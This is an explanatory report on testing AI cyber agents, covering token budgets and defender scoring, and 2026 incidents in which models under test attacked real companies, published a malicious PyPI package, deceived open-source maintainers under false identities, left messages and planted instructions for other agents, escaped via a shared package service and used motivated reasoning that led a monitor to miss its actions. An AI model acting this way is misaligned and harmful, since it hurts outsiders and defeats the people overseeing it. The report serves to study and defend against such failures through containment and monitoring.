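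Each further gain also takes more tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds five points, the next five points take another 20 million tokens and the five after that another 40 million. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

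A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. That is affordable for one run, but the total grows quickly over many tasks with several runs each. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the study, suggests choosing a budget by looking at

cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

Suppose a tester does ten runs at each of three budgets. With the small budget, runs cost $5 each and one succeeds, so a success costs $50. With the medium budget, runs cost $12 each and four succeed, at $30 per success. With the large budget, runs cost $40 each and five succeed, at $80 per success. The medium budget has the lowest cost per success, so it is the most useful for estimating what an attack would cost. A tester who wants to know how much the model can do at all has to go beyond the medium budget, because the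 large one produces a fifth success.

More tokens do not help on every task. McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, added only 0.3 percentage points. On a medical test, every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, as an attacker can by trying a password.

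Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones do, so the budget affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI measures progress on its shorter cyber tasks with a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would take. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across the past year's models, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. AISI still uses the 2.5 million limit for comparisons over time, because without it the newest models solve too many of the tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon. It admits that this limit understates what they can do.

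An evaluator can also use the same number of tokens for one long run or several short ones. On TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, McFadyen and colleagues found that with 10 million tokens in total, ten short attempts solved 72% of the tasks and one long attempt solved 66%. The short attempts did better only when the total was above about 5 million, since each needs enough tokens to make progress. On *The Last Ones*, dividing 100 million tokens among ten runs would leave each with 10 million, too few for any model AISI tested to finish.

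Feedback and stopping rules also affect scores. In the non-cyber tests, agents could keep submitting answers until they ran out of tokens or another model judged that they were repeating themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, repeated answers added 25 points when the software told the agent whether each answer was right and 9 when it did not. McFadyen and colleagues made no such comparison for the cyber tests. An agent in a range already gets some feedback, since a login either works or fails, but announcing every completed step could reveal that it is on the intended route, which a real attacker would have to find out alone. The Fudan agents could also stop when they thought they had finished, so their scores partly reflect how easily they gave up.

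### Measuring a defender

A defending agent needs several scores, because it can usually improve one at the expense of another.

Detection time runs from the attacker's first action to the defender's first correct alert. Testers have to decide how to count attacks that the defender never notices. Suppose one defender notices six of ten attacks, each after 10 minutes, and another notices all ten, each after 30 minutes. If the testers leave out the missed attacks, the first defender looks three times as fast. If they count each miss as the full length of a two-hour run, the first defender's average rises to 54 minutes, which is slower than the second defender's 30.

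A defender that raises the alarm constantly will detect every attack almost at once, so testers also have to count false alarms, preferably in some runs without an attacker. Even a low false alarm rate can burden staff. A defender that checks the network every 30 seconds makes 2,880 checks a day, and if 1% of them raise false alarms, staff will get about 29 a day.

Containment is how well the defender limits the attack after detecting it. One measure is the number of further machines the attacker takes over, which evaluators can verify with marker files like those in the Fudan ranges. Quick detection doesn't guarantee good containment. At the imitation technology company, alias2-mini detected the attacker sooner than Claude Opus 4.6 but lost more machines.

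The last measure is how much of the organisation's service keeps running. Simulated staff can make ordinary requests throughout the run, and testers can compare the success rate with that of a run with no attacker or defender. If 98% of requests succeed in that baseline run and 83% succeed when both are active, the attack and the defence together have lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points. Another run with the attacker but no defender helps to separate their effects.

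A single score that combines losses from intrusions and downtime, like the one Nyberg and colleagues used, makes it easy to rank defenders. If testers also publish the two losses separately, a hospital that can't tolerate downtime and a bank that would rather shut down than lose data can each apply their own weights.

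## How tests reached real systems in 2026

All of these scores rest on the assumption that the agent acts only inside the range. In 2026 that assumption proved false in tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected that people were lumping the cases together although the boundary had failed in different ways. Anthropic's and Meta's models had an Internet connection that someone had mistakenly left open. AISI deliberately gave its agents a connection. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models got out of a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test.

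### Claude models and the open connection

Irregular, a security company, builds capture-the-flag challenges for several AI developers and helps run them. Its tests of Anthropic's Claude models were supposed to run offline, but the machines had Internet access. Anthropic told each model in the prompt that it was in a simulation without Internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that neither company had known about the connection.

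Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cyber tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the Internet. It had used an AI agent to search the transcripts quickly, and the search missed some. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

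It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to security. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of Internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

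| Model | Runs | What it reached | Harm | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Outside systems, after it failed to abort its task | No worse than in the other incidents, by Anthropic's preliminary assessment | Not stated |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company with the fictional target's name | Took login details, downloaded user data and deleted records | The model never stopped because the company was real |
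| Mythos 5 | 1 | A public software registry and a security company | 15 real systems ran its malicious package | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Unauthorised access | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional company in the exercise happened to share its name with a little-known real website. Irregular normally checks for such matches but missed this one, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The exercise simulated a malicious employee trying to reach a company's database. The model had the fictional company's name and the internal addresses where it should have found the target. In all four runs, it had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real site on the Internet and attacked that instead. The real site had weak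 security, so basic techniques were enough.

Mythos 5 harmed companies other than its target. It published its package on PyPI, the registry from which most people install Python software, so that the fictional company's systems would install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. These were probably all operated by security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of the systems leaked login details, which the model used to get into that company's live database. The damage could have been greater if ordinary programmers had installed the package.

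Anthropic found the January incident after about seven months, and the earliest of the other three incidents after about three months. It initially reached two of the three attacked organisations it tried to contact in July, and neither had detected the intrusion.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular's environments also let other developers' models onto the Internet. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website because of a name clash. The model had exploited a basic weakness, then found and used login details for the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data.

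Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. A spokesperson told CNN that a mistake by Irregular had given Meta's Muse Spark model Internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's system (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

Google followed on 18 September, confirming that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The model guessed passwords in one case and used login details it found in a public repository in the other two. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had stopped each time it realised the company was real (The Straits Times, 2026, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Irregular said it had notified all the developers concerned in late July, about seven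 weeks before Google publicly confirmed the attacks. Google did so only after a newspaper had reported them.

Irregular maintains that the later disclosures concern the same issue as Anthropic's first one, and that the issue arose from a single test scenario. That explanation fits the cases with the shared name, but it can't account for every incident, because Anthropic's first three came from three different scenarios. The Mythos 5 and research-model incidents didn't involve the shared name, but they did depend on the open connection.

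According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the developers blamed a faulty set-up involving Irregular, while Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular considers controlled Internet access essential to some realistic tests. If Irregular expected a test to have access and the developer did not, that could explain why a model ran online with a prompt written for an offline test.

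### AISI's test of July 2026

AISI had opened the Internet connection mainly so its agents could download tools. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but on the Internet AISI relied mainly on the agents to keep to their task. EDRM (2026), an association for specialists in electronic evidence, therefore called this a failure of authorisation and warned against confusing it with a sandbox escape.

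The test compared an existing range with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the permitted scope, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

About one in 12 of AISI's runs went out of scope, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. The two rates aren't really comparable, because AISI set one difficult challenge with Internet access in every run, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have had access, whatever the task. Irregular's own figure, fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, has the same drawback as Anthropic's. It shows how rare the incidents were overall, but is little help in estimating how often an agent attacks a real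 company when its task is going badly and it has Internet access.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It created false identities, used one to vouch for the code and wrote to the maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. A suspicious member of the public ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

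AISI learned of this on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring alerted its security team to data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within about an hour, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the out-of-scope activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no system for watching the runs as they happened. It found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

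Some prompts were also wrong. According to a reader's comment on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) that summarises the technical report, some runs on the new, harder range had received the instructions for the old one. The agents in those runs could wrongly conclude that they had no permitted way to reach the flag.

Some runs also influenced others. One agent left public messages inviting others to cooperate, along with accounts and files they could reuse, and later agents found them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the Internet, though there is no evidence that anyone contacted it. Its run might have gone differently without the other agent's token, so the ten runs can't be counted as ten independent decisions to go out of scope.

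### What made the incidents possible

Many of the agents left the range after failing to make progress inside it. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model both had trouble reaching their simulated targets, and some of AISI's agents had instructions that made the task look impossible. Irregular noticed that its incidents usually happened late, often hundreds of turns into a run. These cases suggest that agents look outside the range when the intended route seems blocked, although a long run also gives an agent more opportunities to leave.

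Difficulty can't be the whole cause. In some of AISI's runs, the agent had the correct instructions and still went out of scope. To estimate how much the wrong prompts contributed, one would need to know how often agents went out of scope with each kind of prompt.

The limits of the task were unclear as well. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt did, but it gave no rules for using the Internet. The security writer Schneier read AISI's prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules instead of breaking them. That conclusion seems too generous to the models in the case of the open-source project. A human security tester with a list of permitted targets would normally assume that everything else was off limits, and would hardly need a separate rule against deceiving strangers.

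To test whether clearer limits would have helped, Anthropic later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with an added message saying that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when this was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. It never stopped without the message.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) restarted Mythos 5 from an edited summary of its work on the open-source project and gave it simulated replies instead of Internet access. The summary included a section instructing the model not to attack and many signs that the maintainer was a real outsider, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. Clear limits would therefore probably have prevented many of the out-of-scope actions, but not all, especially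 in runs that lasted more than a day.

Martin thought the failure common to all the cases was a lack of monitoring. Irregular said monitoring is difficult because logs from a hacking test are full of attacks, so software that looks for suspicious behaviour raises an alarm about nearly everything. Testers also work fast, usually completing thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours.

This explanation fits AISI's test better than Irregular's own. AISI had to distinguish a permitted download from an attack on an uninvolved party. On a range that is supposed to be offline, any successful connection to the outside is a sign that something is wrong, so nobody has to interpret the agent's behaviour to notice it. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the Internet beforehand and watching the logs during the runs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

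All the Claude runs also lacked the usual cyber classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous uses of a model, and AISI had switched off the classifiers in its test. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it examined closely. The tests were meant to measure what the models could do without classifiers, so leaving them off was not a mistake in itself, but it removed a barrier that might have prevented the incidents despite the open connection. AISI had judged open Internet access with disabled classifiers acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

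### Operational failure or model misconduct

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training that should make a model act as its developer intends. By September, it placed more blame on the models.

There is a good case for the operational explanation. Models from several developers attacked real companies from the same testing company's environments, which suggests that the set-up was at fault. Irregular argued that one of the sites was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in, so the incident revealed little about any particular model. But Irregular sells its tests to the companies that make those models. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point when she told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worried that talk of AI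 "going rogue" hides the decisions people made. Willison was likewise not surprised that agents with open Internet access and no classifiers had attacked real targets.

Internet access can't explain why the models behaved differently, because every run in AISI's test had it. Of the 122 runs, 112 stayed within scope. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 3% and the other five models in none. Some of that difference may come from chance, the shared accounts or which runs had the wrong prompts. The deception is harder to attribute to the set-up, because although the connection allowed Mythos 5 to contact the maintainers, nobody had told it to lie to them.

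In a more controlled comparison, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target, and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
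| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

All eight models faced the same scenarios, so most of the spread in their rates must come from the models themselves. This is the best evidence against a purely operational explanation, but it does not show that the models with the lowest rates are safe. The newer Claude models were more likely to suspect that researchers were testing their alignment, which may have made them more cautious. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than harm or scope, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier.

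The real incidents are weaker evidence about individual models. Anthropic's research model stopped after it recognised that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 carried on, and in July Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models behave better. But when Anthropic later replayed the research model's run from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most of the replays, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance.

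Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, told Scientific American that similar behaviour in several developers' models suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. This is compatible with Mitchell's point about human decisions, because the models' tendency to pursue a task beyond its limits made an attack more likely, and the people running the tests had given the models a way to reach real victims.

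The operational failure is the more important explanation for the harm and attempted harm to outsiders in Irregular's and AISI's tests, because an effective block on Internet access would have stopped those attacks whichever model was running. This doesn't apply to OpenAI's case, where the environment was isolated and the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

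## Keeping the range separate from production systems

OpenAI's models got out of a supposedly closed environment through a service that OpenAI had let them use. Testers who call a range isolated are making a claim about every path out of it, including those opened on purpose. One overlooked path makes the claim false, and an agent stuck on its task may spend hours looking for one.

### The paths out

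AISI's sandboxing protocol, published in 2025, grades isolation on three axes: the tools a model may use, the machine that hosts it, and the network. Host isolation matters because an agent that escapes its virtual machine can try to reach anything the underlying physical server can reach.

Credentials can also give an agent access to production systems. A builder who copies a real company's files to make a range convincing may copy a working password with them, and that password works from any machine that can connect to the service.

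An agent can also affect systems outside the range through people, for example when someone runs a command that it suggests. The agent may learn whom to approach. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still named AISI, inferred the identity of one of its operators and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research.

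After a run, testers take logs, programs and documents out of the range for analysis. Any of these may contain malicious code. Text can also be dangerous if another AI model reads it, because the agent may have put hidden instructions in it. In its July test, AISI found that an agent had tried to plant such instructions where it expected other AI systems to pick them up.

Shared services are the easiest path to overlook. OpenAI's test machines could not contact public software registries directly, so they got software from an internal package service. Agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the Internet. They also used it to leave messages for agents in other runs, which required no flaw because OpenAI had given many agents the same login.

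A builder can look for such paths by drawing every machine and service as a point, with an arrow from A to B if A can send requests to B. OpenAI's test machines had no arrow to the Internet, but they had one to the package service, which did. Since an agent may take over anything it can reach, the range is isolated only if no chain of arrows leads from the agent's machine to an outside system. Every permitted service is therefore part of the boundary and needs as much protection as the firewall. The builder could remove the package service's arrow to the Internet by loading the packages beforehand and then disconnecting the service from the Internet.

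### What each layer guards against

| Layer | Guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking egress by default | Connections nobody planned | A permitted service has its own way out |
| Connecting only to the model's interface, with keys kept outside | Theft of the keys, and use of the connection for anything else | Someone leaves a key in a settings file |
| Separate hardware or accounts | Damage to the tester's other systems | Outsiders get no protection from this |
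| Stronger virtualisation | Attacks on the host machine | The hypervisor has an unknown flaw |
| No real credentials | Logins to real services | The agent finds real credentials online |
| A live monitor that can stop the run | Failures of the other layers | The monitor reacts too late or misses the action |
| Rebuilding after each run | Files and accounts left for later agents | Earlier agents left things outside the range |

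The range needs some connection to the model, which usually runs on its developer's servers. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a guide to its Inspect testing software, describes how to keep that connection away from the agent's tools. The program that runs the test stays outside the sandbox, and only tool actions, such as executing a command, happen inside. The machine that runs the commands therefore doesn't need to contact the model or hold a key for it.

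Separate hardware mainly protects the tester. Anthropic ran the tests behind its July disclosures on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data, but the models still attacked other companies. Irregular points out that most security products protect an organisation from attackers, while few protect everyone else from a capable attacker inside it. Blocking egress protects those outsiders, so it matters most in a range.

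Whether layers fail independently matters more than how many there are. Suppose each of three layers has a 1 in 20 chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, all three layers will be faulty in 1 test in 8,000, but if every fault comes from a mistake in a shared settings file that breaks all three, the chance is 1 in 20. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security objective. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines and restricts their traffic both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. It has also added controls meant to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network limits.

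Rebuilding has to include the shared services. If testers restore every virtual machine but leave the package service as it was, the next agent can still read messages the previous agent left there. Testers can't restore the public Internet, where one of AISI's agents left accounts and files for later agents.

### What malware researchers learned

Malware researchers faced this conflict long before people began testing AI agents. Much malware does very little unless it can receive commands from a server on the Internet, but once connected it may send spam or attack strangers' machines. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes a "farm" of deliberately infected machines that the team had run for six years.

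In GQ, all traffic between the infected machines and the Internet passes through a gateway. For each new connection, the gateway consults a separate containment server, which decides whether to forward the connection, limit its rate, drop it, redirect it to a different destination, reflect it to a harmless "sink" server inside the farm, or rewrite its contents. Keeping the decisions on a separate server lets the researchers change a policy without changing the software that enforces it. The gateway also limits how many connections a machine can make, regardless of the policy.

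Kreibich and colleagues began each policy by forbidding everything. They ran the malware with all its traffic going to the sink, studied what it tried to send, and then allowed the narrowest exception that would let it receive orders, such as one for web requests whose addresses followed a particular pattern. They repeated this until the malware worked and its attacks stayed inside.

Even narrow exceptions had unexpected consequences. The team once let malware called Waledac send a single test email to a Gmail server, because Waledac stopped working when it didn't receive Google's usual greeting. The farm's machines soon appeared on a public blacklist because Google recognised an unusual word in Waledac's own greeting. With another malware family, Storm, the sink intercepted attempts by the machines relaying its orders to log in to other people's servers and insert malicious code into web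 pages, although published accounts said these machines did not carry out attacks themselves. A looser policy based on those accounts would have let the attacks through.

Deng, Shi and Mirkovic (2017), in *Understanding Malware's Network Behaviors using Fantasm*, measured how much malware behavior full isolation hides. They ran 2,994 recent samples on the DETER testbed for five minutes under each of two policies. The first policy blocked everything. Under the second, they decided how to handle each type of connection based on whether the malware needed it, whether they could fake the reply, and whether letting it out was risky. They faked replies to email, file transfers and checks that a machine was reachable, let out web requests and name lookups, and dropped the rest. They also stopped any sample that made too many connections without getting a reply, since that suggests scanning or flooding.

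Of the 1,737 samples that used the network, 78% made more connections under the partial policy. Deng and colleagues call the policy safe because they received no complaints in twelve weeks and their address appeared on none of 203 blacklists. That is reasonable evidence against spam and flooding, but weak evidence against a quiet break-in, which the victim may never notice.

Several assumptions behind these systems fail for an AI agent. GQ's method relies on running the same malware repeatedly until its behavior is familiar, but an agent may do something in its thousandth run that it did in none of the others. Limiting the number of connections doesn't help much either, because an agent can do harm with one well-written email to a stranger.

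Deng and colleagues could treat web traffic as low-risk because their samples mostly seemed to use it to fetch files and orders. An agent may use it to read a manual, attack a website or publish malicious software, and these can look alike from outside an encrypted connection. Kreibich and colleagues foresaw this problem and thought they could run malware safely until its attacks and control traffic became too blended to tell apart, as they normally are for an agent with web access.

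GQ's builders also assumed that malware could not break out of its virtual machine. Anthropic no longer assumes this, and has its unreleased models attack its virtualisation software to find the weaknesses first. Disguising the testbed is also harder with AI agents. Deng and colleagues hid theirs from their samples by changing a few settings, such as the registered user's name. That works on a program that checks a fixed list of signs, but OpenClaw could work out that it is in a testbed from clues that nobody had thought to hide.

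Starting with everything forbidden still works. It suits a range better than it suited malware research because the builder can often provide, inside the range, whatever the agent would otherwise need from outside.

### What Anthropic asked of outside testers

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It had usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts, and only after the runs had ended. On 31 August, it published the practices it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, which it says it also follows itself.

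By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox with no Internet access and no outside connection except to the model's interface. The tester has to verify this isolation before every evaluation. This check would have revealed the open connection in Irregular's environments.

The model under test then looks for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to escape. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, and the sandbox has no Internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length. A handful of failed attempts is not enough to call a sandbox secure. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 failed attempts it could be 1%, which would mean about 50 escapes if the model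 tried as hard in each of 5,000 test runs, though most runs will not involve such determined attempts.

Testers also have to confirm that the task is solvable in principle, a practice that OpenAI's figures support. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the ones that agents discussed in their improvised messages, so an agent was about 47 times as likely to bring up a given unsolved task as a given solved one. This may be partly because agents work longer on tasks they can't finish, and OpenAI found that longer work also made them more likely to join in.

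A builder who has a working solution can easily check that a task is solvable, but this is much harder when the task is to find a flaw nobody has found before. Removing every task that no model has solved would remove the unsolvable ones, but also the tasks that best measure the next model.

Every prompt has to state the permitted targets, actions and network limits. Anthropic wants the limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims like "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, but the claim would be false and may lead the agent to think the real sites it reaches are part of the simulation. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, though, a statement of scope worked much less well once it was a few turns old, so a prompt can't replace a technical block.

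The last practice is continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor must be given the scope of the exercise, and it must end the run and alert a person if the agent goes beyond it. For its internal tests, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected Internet access, and blocks the action before it runs. Reviewing logs afterwards is not enough because some actions can't be undone, such as publishing a package that people outside the test then install.

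### What AISI changed

AISI is building detailed network controls into its ranges, and testers there now have to justify Internet access each time instead of getting it by default. The July test had no network sandboxing, which surprised Willison. AISI said it already used such controls in all its other evaluations, which makes the ranges an odd exception, since agents there were told to attack.

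AISI is also adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and more checks that the prompt is correct and the intended route works. It now holds that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its limits, as containment largely did in July.

Some of the remaining work is administrative. Irregular intends to recheck its fictional company names before each run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the first check. It also wants to document each test's set-up with the customer. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees scope, Internet access, credentials and stopping conditions with outside testers. These measures address misunderstandings like the one that left Irregular's environments online, which better virtualisation would not have prevented.

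### Whether agents should have live Internet access

Real attackers download tools, read documentation and look up newly published weaknesses. Irregular argues that an attack scenario without Internet access can therefore be too unrealistic to serve the purpose of the test. Developers use test results to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a test that underestimates the model could lead them to release it with too few. The case for live access depends heavily on how much the lack of it lowers a model's score, but Irregular gives no figure for this.

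The main argument against live access is that the people at the other end of the connection have not agreed to take part. Live access can also distort the result. An agent may find a published solution and score too high, or find something left by an earlier run. *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* (Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti) describes a related problem with malware whose behaviour depends on outside servers. Researchers don't control those servers, so the same sample may behave differently the next time it runs.

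A mirror can provide much of what supporters of a live connection want. It can hold the tools and documentation, and the builder can update it before each round of tests to include recent weaknesses. It can't supply open-ended search, which is a real drawback. It also can't supply working accounts on real services or real people to deceive, but using those would involve outsiders, so testers should simulate them even if they allow a live connection for other purposes.

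| Purpose of the test | Suitable access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent can move through a company network | Full isolation, with tools already installed | The agent can't fetch a tool nobody expected it to need |
| Comparing models over time | Frozen mirror | The contents become outdated |
| What an attacker could do with current information | Mirror updated before each round | Scores from different rounds are harder to compare |
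| Whether an agent stays within scope | Full isolation, with simulated outsiders | The agent may suspect a simulation |
| How well an agent researches on the open web | Filtered live access, with a monitor that can stop the run | Some risk to outsiders remains |

AISI has shown that testing whether an agent respects its limits doesn't require real outsiders. Its September 2026 comparison of how often OpenAI's models attempt supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others install, used simulations where the attacks could not reach anyone.

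Because sites approved for downloads may also accept uploads, a filter for live access should only retrieve pages, have no logins and record every request. OpenAI has gone further for its high-risk work, which can no longer reach the Internet directly or through another service. That work can get web pages only from a service that supplies stored copies. Other research can fetch live pages through the same service with OpenAI's case-by-case approval. The service is part of the boundary, as the package service was, so a flaw in it could open the same kind of path.

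## What the agent believes about where it is

Egress rules work regardless of what the agent believes about its surroundings. If they fail, its beliefs matter, because an agent that attacks everything it thinks is part of an exercise may attack a third party's server. "Belief" here means only what the agent treats as true in its reasoning and actions.

An agent can believe that a range is the real world. This harms nobody as long as the isolation holds, and testers want the agent to believe it when they are testing behaviour. But it can spoil a test of capability, because an agent that thinks it is attacking a real company may hold back, and the tester may mistake its caution for a lack of skill.

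The opposite error, mistaking the real world for a range, can hurt outsiders and also happens outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that its models indicated they were in a simulation 0.76% of the time during internal deployment.

A correct belief can affect a test too:

| | The agent takes it for real | The agent takes it for a range |
|---|---|---|
| It is a range | Behaviour is informative, but refusals may hide skill | Skill is easier to see, but behaviour may be worse than outside (nothing seems at stake) or better (someone seems to be watching) |
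| It is real | The agent can weigh the harm, but may attack anyway | The agent may attack outsiders as part of the exercise |

### How Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were simulations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no Internet access, and ranges often contain realistic details. The evidence for this belief was mostly the models' written reasoning, some of which already fit poorly with the July account. Mythos 5 had noted that publishing its malicious package on the real Internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

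By the end of August, Anthropic suspected the models of recklessness and of motivated reasoning, meaning that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The September assessment confirmed both. In it, Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

For that assessment, researchers reread the models' reasoning. They also stopped a saved transcript partway through and asked the model questions, such as whether its actions might affect real systems. They edited transcripts, for example by adding signs that a server was real, and reran the model from the edit to see whether it acted differently. Finally, they inspected the model's internal activity with two tools. One describes the activity in sentences, and the other measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes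 a given word.

All of these methods have weaknesses. Models don't write down everything that influences them, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. A rerun starts from a transcript that may already contain bad behaviour, and the model may continue it. The tool that produces sentences sometimes makes things up.

### Mythos 5

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only 1%. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation, and for the rest it had not addressed whether the system was real.

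Bias explains only part of that gap. The fresh copies had not seen the prompt saying there was no Internet access, and a careful reasoner who had seen it would also have needed more convincing. Mythos 5's behavior in the reruns is harder to excuse. Just as it was about to commit to its plan, researchers added signs that it was dealing with a real system. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. A line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public Internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

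The agent's answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Soon after committing to the plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. By about action 250 of nearly 1,900, this had fallen to about 15%, even though it had seen more signs of the real Internet by then. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time.

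The internal evidence is weaker. The model called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, and in 44 of those the sentence-producing tool described something real. Anthropic considers this only weakly suggestive.

AISI's incident fits the same pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer of the open-source project was real. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects have one too. All 15 kinds favoured the conclusion that the situation was simulated. Motivated reasoning would produce this skew, but the maintainer was real, so arguments for that conclusion were more likely to be valid anyway.

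Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Without that reasoning, the system flagged about 50%.

### The replica of the whole Internet

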